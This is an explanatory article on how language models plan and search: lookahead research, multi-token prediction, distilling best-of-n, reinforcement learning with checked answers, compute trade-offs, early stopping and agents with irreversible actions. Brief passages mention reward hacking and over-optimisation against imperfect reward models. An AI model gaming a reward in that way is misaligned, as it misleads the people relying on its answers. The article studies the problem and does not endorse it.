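Models trained on ordinary text do prepare some later words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, features that stood for possible final words, such as "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line that led naturally to a different rhyme, so the plan affected the earlier words in the line as well as the rhyme.

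Planning one rhyme is much simpler than a search with many dependent steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used path-star graphs to measure how many such steps a model can complete in a single pass. The arms of each graph were equally long, and longer arms required more steps. The model had to name only the first node on the correct arm, without written reasoning, so scoring above chance required looking ahead.

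| Model | Greatest depth with results above chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples but not fine-tuned | 7 steps |
| Models allowed to write out the backward search | 20 steps, the most tested |

A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance with any number of arms, which is a generous test. Adding layers to the small transformer did not get it past three steps. Models fine-tuned on five-step problems could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing. The networks could therefore carry out longer plans than they could discover from final answers alone. Earlier work had reached at least 15 steps by including easier problems in training. When the model could write out the search, it learned the 20-step version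 within 20 updates.

These results come from one artificial task, but they suggest that a model can learn to give the result of a short search directly in its next-token probabilities, and that a longer search requires either carefully staged training or writing out intermediate steps.

### Training models to look further ahead

Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict several future tokens at each position, with a separate output layer for each token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the additional outputs only during training and generated one token at a time as usual, so the answers took no extra computation. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% whatever the amount of data. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000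 examples.

The gains on harder tasks varied. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy on a set of satisfiability problems from 10.4% to 87.5%, but on Countdown, a generalised version of the Game of 24, it raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%. Predicting more tokens did not always help. Satisfiability accuracy fell from 69.5% with three tokens to 63.1% with four.

The benefit of multi-token prediction comes only partly from removing the Clever Hans cheat. The researchers built a tree-shaped task that branches at every node, so the model can never determine the next node just by looking up the previous one. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. For a simplified two-layer network, they proved that multi-token prediction leads the model to reason backwards. The extra output gives the first layer its own training signal to find the end node, and the second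 layer then looks up the node before it. Next-token training alone mixes the signals for the two layers.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, changed the training data instead of the network. Their method, Trelawney, copies a later part of the answer and inserts it, between special markers, before the point where the model has to choose. On path-star graphs with five-node paths, this raised accuracy from chance to 100%, even with ordinary generation. With two arms and ten-node paths, accuracy stayed at about 50% with ordinary generation but reached 91% when the model first wrote its own intermediate goal. Again, the model needed to write out part of its plan only for the longer paths.

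In latent lookahead (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026, *Thinking into the Future*), the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times before it writes a token, which adds computation without adding text. The model is trained so that these internal steps predict the next several tokens, and it can revise its first prediction using the later ones. In a Sudoku, for instance, two digits may seem possible in one cell until the model works out that a later cell needs one of them. The comparison below includes a model with the same number of uninformative "pause" tokens, to test whether extra computation alone is enough. The figures are accuracy in percent.

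| Task | Next-token training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (logical reasoning) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Pause tokens account for about half of the gain on the small Sudoku and very little on the large one. They are an imperfect control, because they can run in parallel while the internal steps run one after another. Latent lookahead still searches, but inside the network, and this slows down every answer that uses it.

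Training that improves lookahead can make next-token prediction worse. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that three rival methods, which add token-prediction objectives, made it significantly worse. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches a model to predict its next internal state, solved close to 100% of path-star problems. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from puzzles and small networks, though developers of large models, including DeepSeek, have adopted multi-token prediction.

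### Imitating the output of best-of-n

A developer with a working search can use it to produce training data. The simplest way is to run best-of-n on many questions and fine-tune the model on the answers it selects. This discards n − 1 of every n samples, and several methods from 2024 make better use of them.

Variational best-of-n, proposed by Amini, Vieira and colleagues in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), turns the imitation into reinforcement learning. Let F(y) again be the probability that a sample from the base model scores no higher than y. When every answer is improbable and ties are rare, best-of-n returns y with probability close to n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π(y). The divergence of a trained model π_θ from that distribution is then

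KL(π_θ ‖ π) − (n − 1) · average of ln F(y) − ln n

with the average taken over the trained model's answers. Minimising this is the same as maximising a reward of (n − 1) · ln F(y) minus the divergence from the base model. For n = 16, an answer of median score gets a reward of −10.4, one at the 90th percentile gets −1.6 and one at the 99th gets −0.15. The reward depends only on rank and can never exceed zero, so an answer with an absurdly high score gains almost nothing over one that is merely very good.

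BOND, from Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), combines this divergence with the one in the opposite direction, which penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-n would return. It also trains the model in stages. If a model has learned to imitate best-of-2, taking the best of two of its answers amounts to best-of-4, so four such stages reach best-of-16 while drawing only two samples at a time, but errors in the imitation carry over from one stage to the next. BoNBoN, from Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), fine-tunes the model on the best of n answers and also trains it to prefer the best answer to the worst.

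All three methods pass the scorer's mistakes on to the trained model. If best-of-16 often returns a fluent wrong answer because the reward model scores it too highly, a model that imitates best-of-16 perfectly will return that answer just as often.

### Expert iteration and reinforcement learning

Expert iteration repeats the cycle of search and imitation. The model attempts many problems, a checker keeps the correct answers, the developer fine-tunes the model on them, and the improved model attempts the problems again. If the fine-tuning were perfect, one round on the two-step example would give exactly the target distribution.

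On a large set of problems, correct answers to the easy ones dominate the training data unless the developer corrects for it. If the model attempts each problem 16 times, one that it solves 90% of the time yields 14.4 correct answers on average, while one that it solves 1% of the time yields 0.16. All 16 attempts at the harder problem fail 85% of the time. A stronger search helps most on such problems because it can find correct answers that plain sampling would miss, and the model can then learn from them. AlphaProof was trained this way, with Lean checking the proofs.

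Reinforcement learning with checked answers (RLVR) also uses the failures. GRPO, for example, draws a group of answers to the same problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When all the answers in a group are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from that group. For a problem with a 2% success rate and groups of 16, 72% of groups are all wrong.

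### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' pass@k before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, often dozens or hundreds, the original models solved more of the problems. Most of the trained models' solutions were ones the original models could already produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce correct answers but does not extend the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, did extend that range.

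The curves can cross, for example, on a benchmark with two problems. Suppose the original model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The target distribution of KL-regularised training would not produce such a crossover. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k could not fall for any k or any question. A crossover therefore shows that training has not reached this target, probably because it rewards the correct answers that happen to be sampled and neglects the rest. The drop in pass@k is then a fault of the training procedure, and a better procedure might avoid it.

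Wen and colleagues made one of the two main replies in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), arguing that pass@k counts the original model's lucky answers as successes. When they counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also sound, the trained model did better at every value of k they tested on recent AIME problems. Luck matters most at large k, where the crossover appears, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts at an AIME problem has many chances to guess the answer. But they relied on a language model to judge the reasoning, and luck explains less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

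The other reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The method kept the model's output varied and periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed on every attempt. Gains were largest on tasks where the original was weak, while coverage barely changed or fell on some mathematics problems where it was already strong.

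A model that fails every attempt may still have a small chance of success, so those failures do not prove that it lacked the ability before training. The distinction matters little to a user, because raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two makes a problem solvable in practice either way. Studies from 2026 still report losses of coverage after such training. Together, the results suggest that short training mostly concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce, and that longer and more varied training can add new ones on some tasks.

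### Learning from checks or from examples

A developer can also train a model on correct solutions written by an expert, with no checker. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared this kind of imitation with verifier-based methods in theory. The imitation method learns from n correct expert solutions, while the verifier-based method learns from scores for n of the base model's own answers. Verifier-based methods include both best-of-n with a learned scorer and reinforcement learning, so the paper compares kinds of feedback, not search with training.

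In their analysis, an answer has a limit of H tokens and scores one point for every token from the moment it contains the correct solution, so faster solutions score higher. A model that solves the problem at token 600 of 1,000 scores about 400 points. In the worst case, with n training examples, any imitation method falls short of the best expert by at least the order of H/√n points, while a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most the order of H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the first gap grows like √H and the second stays constant.

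The result depends on two conditions. First, the base model's answers must be heterogeneous, meaning here that they vary widely in how many tokens they need to reach a solution. This makes imitation difficult because the examples train the model toward conflicting behavior. Second, the base model must have a reasonable chance of producing answers that score clearly above its own average, so that the checker has better answers to reward.

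The factor √H is a difference in points, not a ratio of success rates. With H = 10,000 and 10,000 examples, the guaranteed gap is about 100 points out of a possible 10,000, ignoring constants. That is 1% of the maximum, and this percentage shrinks as H grows. However, the theorem gives a minimum for hard cases, and the gaps in experiments can be larger.

Setlur and colleagues compared best-of-n, using a learned scorer, with imitation of solutions that contained several wrong attempts followed by a correct one. They tested Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on MATH. Best-of-n reached the same accuracy as imitation with about an eighth of the tokens. It was 4.7 percentage points more accurate on the most heterogeneous problems, but imitation was 2.1 points more accurate on the least heterogeneous ones. A simple best-of-n also beat s1, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning,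 when both used the same number of tokens.

Training may not need a checker in practice. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own answers, then train it so that the statistical features of those answers match those of reference answers. In their experiments, this was as accurate as reinforcement learning with checked answers, without any reward. The result is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' worst-case theorem, but it suggests that some of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary imitation comes from training on the model's own output.

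### What a trained model gives up

Training a model to imitate a search fixes settings that the user could otherwise change for each question. With best-of-n, the user can draw four samples for an easy question and 400 for a hard one, or stop as soon as an answer passes a check. A model trained to imitate best-of-16 has n = 16 built in. The user can still run a search on top of it, but cannot weaken the built-in selection when the reward model proves unreliable on a new kind of question.

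Fine-tuning a model to give the searched answer directly also fixes the scorer. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that fine-tuning does the search computation during training, whereas separate scorers can be combined differently for each task. If each requirement has its own energy function, which is low for answers that meet it, adding the functions favours answers that meet them all. Ten optional requirements allow 1,024 combinations, and a search can handle any of them without a separate training run. This works well only if the scorers are accurate and on comparable scales, and if the search can find answers that satisfy the combination.

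Lost variety makes later changes even harder. Suppose that training on the two-step example has made the model return B1 every time, which is perfect for anyone who wants a correct answer. If a user then adds a requirement that only A2 meets, the trained model will never produce it, while 16 samples from the original model would include A2 96% of the time. A milder form of this occurred in Azizi and colleagues' test, where GRPO had a lower pass@16 than samplers that left the model unchanged.

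Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities less informative. Jelassi and colleagues report that training with checked answers harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. This makes searches less reliable if they use the model's probabilities as scores or use its confidence to decide when to stop. A developer who expects to change the scorer or search further therefore has reason to keep the original model as well as the trained one.

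## The cost of search compared with longer reasoning and larger models

Extra computation on a question can go toward generating more answers, searching step by step, reasoning for longer or running a larger model. Published comparisons differ on which is best, partly because they measure computation differently.

### What to count

Most studies count generated tokens. This leaves out the compute used by the scorer, the memory a long text takes up, and the time the user waits.

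A reward model that reads each finished answer once adds little computation. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) puts it at about 1.2% of inference time or less for best-of-n. A model that reads all the answers together can require much more. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimates that generating five 1,000-token answers with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 70 trillion operations, and having a 3-billion-parameter model read them and write a final answer adds another 30 trillion. One 8,000-token answer from the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 110 trillion.

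Memory matters because a transformer stores internal states for every token so far and reads them all again for each new token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, note that Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB to store the states for 32,000 tokens, although the model itself takes up only 1.2 GB. Qwen3-32B, which is about 50 times as large, needs 8 GB. For N answers of L tokens each to a short question, their cost formula reduces to

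cost = 2·N·P·L + (r + I)·N·D·L²

P is the number of parameters the model uses per token, D is the size of the stored states per token, and r is a constant that depends on the model's design. I is the chip's calculation speed divided by its memory speed. The P term grows in proportion to length, while the D term, which covers attention, grows with the square of length. By their estimate, the D term is 10 to 1,000 times as large as the rest once an answer exceeds about 4,000 tokens.

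*Parallel-Probe* (2026) measures waiting time in sequential tokens, the longest chain of tokens that the model must write one after another, and reports this count separately from total tokens.

### One budget spent in four ways

Suppose a model normally writes 4,000 tokens per answer and the budget is 64,000 tokens. The step-wise search in the table is a beam search that writes 200 tokens at a time, keeps four partial answers and samples four continuations of each. The larger model has 16 times as many parameters, so its 4,000 tokens take as much computation as the smaller model's 64,000, ignoring attention computation.

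| Option | Tokens generated | Sequential tokens | Scorer calls | Stored states read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 independent answers | 64,000 | 4,000 | 16, or none for a vote | 128 million |
| Beam search | 64,000 | 4,000, with 20 pauses | 320 | 128 million, or 37 million with sharing |
| One answer, 16 times as long | 64,000 | 64,000 | none | 2,048 million |
| One answer from the larger model | 4,000 | 4,000 | none | 8 million, each about twice the size |

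Generating the long answer requires reading 16 times as many stored states as generating all 16 short ones, and the user waits for 16 times as many sequential tokens. The larger model reads the fewest, because the stored states grow slowly with model size. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the stored states by a factor of only 1.18. But the larger model needs 16 times as much memory for its weights, and each token usually takes longer to generate.

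The accuracy that longer reasoning or a larger model needs to match search depends on the question. If the base model is right 10% of the time and an exact checker is available, 16 samples include a correct answer 81% of the time, so either alternative would have to be right 81% of the time. If the base model is right only 1% of the time, the required accuracy falls to 15%.

The independent answers can run in parallel, and scoring happens once at the end. Beam search has to pause 20 times, each time until the slowest continuation is finished and scored. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search waits even more because it runs its rollouts one at a time.

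However, on a busy server the total number of tokens also affects waiting time. Kim and colleagues found that Monte Carlo tree search generated fewer tokens than beam search and was slightly more accurate. Under load, the time within which 99% of requests finished was on average 1.64 times shorter with tree search.

Sharing reduces the work for branches that begin with the same text. In the example, the server can store each partial answer once and read it once for all four continuations, which cuts the reads from 128 million to 37 million. Independent answers share only the question, but sharing it still saves a lot if the question is long. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, or $12.50 if they are stored for reuse and $1 when they are reused. Sending a 100,000-token document with 16 separate requests costs $16. If the first request stores it and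 the other 15 reuse it, the cost is $2.75.

### More samples or a larger model

Snell and colleagues argued in 2024 that the best use of extra computation depends on the question's difficulty. Simple revision could be enough for easy questions, while harder ones increasingly needed search guided by a scorer. With extra computation, a small model could match a much larger one on questions it already solved some of the time. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, point out that the 2024 study did not count scorer calls in its computation budget or test reasoning models.

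Later comparisons have been less favourable to small models. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that earlier work overrated small models because it ignored memory reads. For Qwen3 models on AIME 2024, it was better to increase model size to about 14 billion parameters before taking more samples or reasoning for longer. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion. Their best-of-n results assumed a perfect selector, so extra samples would help less with a real one.

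In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), at equal compute, the best arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model was about 13% less accurate than a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model. Both models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have lowered the smaller model's accuracy more.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, compared models with a fixed amount of time. Each had five hours on one GPU to solve 50 olympiad-level problems by majority vote:

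| Model | Answers per problem | Accuracy of one answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 69% | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 | 54% | 28.3 (average of 3 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 61% | 31.0 (average of 3 runs) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 52% | 26 |

Going from 8 answers to 32 lowered the smaller model's score because each answer got less time. The score for 32 is weak evidence, since the three runs with 8 answers ranged from 28 to 35. The larger model's advantage is clearer, and it took little extra computation per token because both models use only some of their parameters for each token, 5.1 billion in the larger and 3.6 billion in the smaller. The larger model's main drawback was memory use, as its weights filled about 75 of the GPU's 80 GB.

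Yang and colleagues compared five cheap models with one attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, measuring cost in dollars and including every call to a judge. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five overall. They tested three ways of spending extra budget on it, and the last column shows the most accurate. Dollar amounts are per task.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one attempt | Flash, one attempt | Flash with extra budget |
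|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mathematics problems | 57 solved, $0.103 | 46 solved, $0.051 | 52 solved, $0.176 |
| 100 programming problems | 93 solved, $0.028 | 99 solved, $0.013 | 99 solved, $0.027 |
| 160 workflows in apps | 148 solved, $0.097 | 78 solved, $0.020 | 82 solved, $0.020 |
| 30 command-line tasks | 13 solved, $1.930 | 3 solved, $0.307 | 3 solved, $0.363 |

In mathematics, the cheap model with three answers and a judge was less accurate and more expensive than the strong model answering once. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, about half price, its cost fell to $0.088 per problem, which made it cheaper than the strong model but still less accurate. In programming, one attempt by Flash was enough. Opus 5.5 also solved 99 of those problems once the researchers supplied a missing software library.

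Extra samples helped or hurt depending on the selection method. In programming, the five cheap models together solved 419 of 500 cases with one attempt each. With three candidates and the same model as judge, they solved only 376, mostly because the judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests solved 453 and cost 12% to 49% less than using the judge. The candidates included a correct program in 457 cases, so this rule missed only four.

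### Parallel answers or longer reasoning

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains of reasoning were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the model was repeatedly told to continue, and about 47% more accurate than one chain forced to an exact length. Both single-chain methods are weak versions of long reasoning, because they push the model past the point where it would normally stop.

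*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent answers with chains of up to eight answers, in which the model was given either one or all of its earlier answers. With Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, independent answers did better on both AIME 2025 and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

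They then tested three possible reasons why independent answers did better than chains. The independent answers had been selected by a vote or by tests, but applying the same selection to the chains did not close the gap. The longer input was not the main reason either, since adding 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming at about 63%. The most likely reason was that the models explored less after seeing an earlier attempt. On one AIME problem whose correct answer was 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer and repeated it as its eighth with almost the same argument.

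The comparison matched the number of answers but not the number of tokens. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had all its earlier programs in context, its reasoning shrank to an average of less than 2,000 tokens by the later attempts. The chains therefore used less computation, which may account for part of the gap.

Training can reverse this result. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason for a while, summarise its progress and continue from the summary. With the same total of 256,000 tokens, one such chain was significantly more accurate than a vote over 16 chains of 16,000 tokens each, but it generated 16 times as many tokens in sequence.

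Longer reasoning also has an advantage on tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on long sequences of such steps. It compared written reasoning at each turn with a vote over several answers produced without it, using the same number of tokens for both. Voting helped slightly, but much less than reasoning did.

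*PaCoRe* (2026) combines the two approaches. It runs many chains in parallel, condenses their findings into short messages, and passes these to the next round of chains. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to work this way scored 94.5% on the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition, using about two million tokens. GPT-5, a leading model from 2025, scored 93.2%.

Parallel sampling can still improve on long reasoning when the model is often right and its wrong answers vary, or when a good checker is available. It helps less once the easy problems are solved, because each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation (*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, 2026).

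### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions. A user with an exact checker can instead draw up to 16 answers, one at a time, and stop at the first correct one. This takes two draws on average if the model is right half the time, and almost 15 if it is right 1% of the time. Drawing in batches of four reduces the waiting time. If the model is right half the time, the first batch is enough 94% of the time, but the average number of draws rises to 4.3.

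Without an exact checker, a method can stop sampling when a learned verifier scores an answer above a threshold, or when one answer leads the vote by a set margin. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), the threshold rule needed about two draws per problem on Countdown to exceed the voting rule's highest accuracy at any budget. The threshold rule can stop after one draw, while the voting rule needs several matching answers.

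Nitarach's system generated eight answers in parallel and cancelled any unfinished ones once four agreed. In a plain vote, the other four could at most have tied. *Best-of-∞* (2025) describes a more flexible rule from earlier work that stops sampling when the runner-up is unlikely to overtake the leading answer. The paper's own stopping rule did at least as well in its tests.

*BEACON* (2025) uses reward-model scores instead. It estimates their average and spread, and stops when the expected improvement from another sample no longer justifies the extra computation. On about a quarter of the AIME 2024 problems, it stopped after three similar, low-scoring answers. This saves computation on problems the model can't solve, but it also ends the search too early on problems the model solves only rarely.

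Stopping early can also prevent over-optimisation when correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out. It does harm when both patterns are reversed, because accuracy then falls before it recovers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found that the harmful case is rare with real reward models. If early stopping were used only when the two average scores differed by at least one point, it could still catch 57% of the cases at risk of reward hacking, and only 0.4% of problems would be potentially harmful cases.

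Tree searches can stop early too. Kim and colleagues ended a search as soon as it found a solution with a high enough score, which reduced the delay for the slowest requests by a factor of 1.38. Their full system also stops unpromising searches and runs several rollouts at once, but its effect on accuracy is less certain. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems fell from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of three problems.

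### Feeding good answers back

Another way to reduce the number of samples needed is to put the model's own best attempts in the prompt. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, treat the base model as a mixture of answering styles, some better than others, learned from different authors. Best-of-n always samples from the same mixture, but a good answer in the prompt makes the model more likely to continue in the style that produced it.

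Suppose the model uses a careful style 10% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. The careful style gives a good answer half the time and the best possible answer 2% of the time. The careless style gives a good answer 5% of the time and never the best one. Best-of-n then needs 500 draws on average to find the best answer, because each draw has a 10% × 2% = 0.2% chance of producing it.

Now suppose that every good answer is ten times as likely under the careful style. After two good answers in the prompt, the careful style has a probability of

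(0.1 × 10²) / (0.1 × 10² + 0.9) = 92%

Finding the two good answers takes about 21 draws. The best answer then has a probability of 1.8% per draw and takes about 55 more draws to find, so the total is roughly 75 draws instead of 500.

Yu and colleagues' method, RF-SeqBoN, adds an answer to the prompt only if its reward reaches a threshold, and at the end it returns the highest-scoring answer of all. They proved that no method that samples only from the original prompt can match the best possible sequential method when the styles differ. The number of samples RF-SeqBoN needs on hard questions can grow with only the square root of the number that best-of-n needs, but it has no advantage on easy questions.

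The proof assumes that the model updates its mixture of styles exactly as probability theory requires, and that high-reward answers reliably identify the best style. If a reward model overrates a bad style, the method will push the language model towards that style. The method also doesn't help when an exact checker marks answers only right or wrong, because the first answer worth adding to the prompt already solves the problem.

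Yu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking on four math benchmarks and one science benchmark. It generally did better than best-of-n and a version that fed back every answer, though on three of the five benchmarks the other methods gradually caught up at large budgets. On MATH500, thresholds from 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.9 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 rejected most of the useful ones.

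These results fit with Gu and colleagues' finding that models tend to repeat what they see, which helps when the earlier answer is good and hurts when it is wrong. The budget in Yu and colleagues' tests counted only samples, even though the method also has to read up to three earlier answers each time and cannot run all its samples in parallel.

### What companies disclose about parallel modes

In August 2025, Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that considers several lines of thought at once and chooses the best answer. It was part of a subscription that then cost $250 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out powerful creative problem-solving AI model Deep Think* (2025). Google's price for Gemini output includes reasoning tokens, so developers pay for longer reasoning even if they never see it.

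OpenAI lists a "pro mode" and a way to coordinate several agents among the features of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's August 2026 token price list, *Flagship models*, has no separate rate for a parallel mode. In its price list for ChatGPT business customers, OpenAI calls the Astra model "GPT-6 Pro", so the name "Pro" does not by itself indicate parallel sampling.

These prices allow a rough comparison of search with a larger model. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as GPT-6 Sol. One answer from Astra therefore costs the same as five answers of equal length from Sol, excluding the cost of choosing among them. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for Astra requests that can wait and double the standard rate for its fast mode, so the same money buys four times as many samples from requests that can wait as from fast ones.

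### Tasks without a checker and actions without an undo

Drafts of an essay or business plan can't be checked exactly or chosen by vote, so someone has to judge them, and the compute this takes depends on the method. With 16 drafts of 1,000 tokens each, a model reads 16,000 tokens to score each draft separately, 240,000 to compare every pair (120 comparisons), or 30,000 to run a knockout tournament (15 comparisons). Using a larger model or longer reasoning instead avoids this step, which is an advantage when the judge is unreliable. Most of the evidence comparing these options at equal compute comes from mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results, so it is a poor guide to which one produces better essays.

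Agents that act in the world can't search as freely, because they can't undo a sent email or a payment the way they can discard a wrong program. If each real attempt has a 5% chance of a serious, irreversible mistake, 16 attempts have a 56% chance of at least one. These agents can search safely only before they act or in a copy of the environment.

Yang and colleagues tested two ways of using extra computation within this limit, on workflows in simulated apps where changes could not be reset. In one, the model wrote several plans, then chose one to carry out. With two plans, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 82 of 160 workflows, compared with 78 without planning. But average success across the five cheap models fell by 4.2 percentage points with two plans and 4.6 with four.

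In the other, the model reviewed its progress after every two steps and added advice to its own history. With these reviews, which can suggest a better next step but cannot undo earlier ones, Flash completed only 55 workflows.

In the planning results, some models often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the agent never started the task. This happened in as many as 117 of 160 workflows for GPT-OSS-120B and 159 of 160 for MiniMax M2.5. The results therefore do not show that comparing plans is useless.
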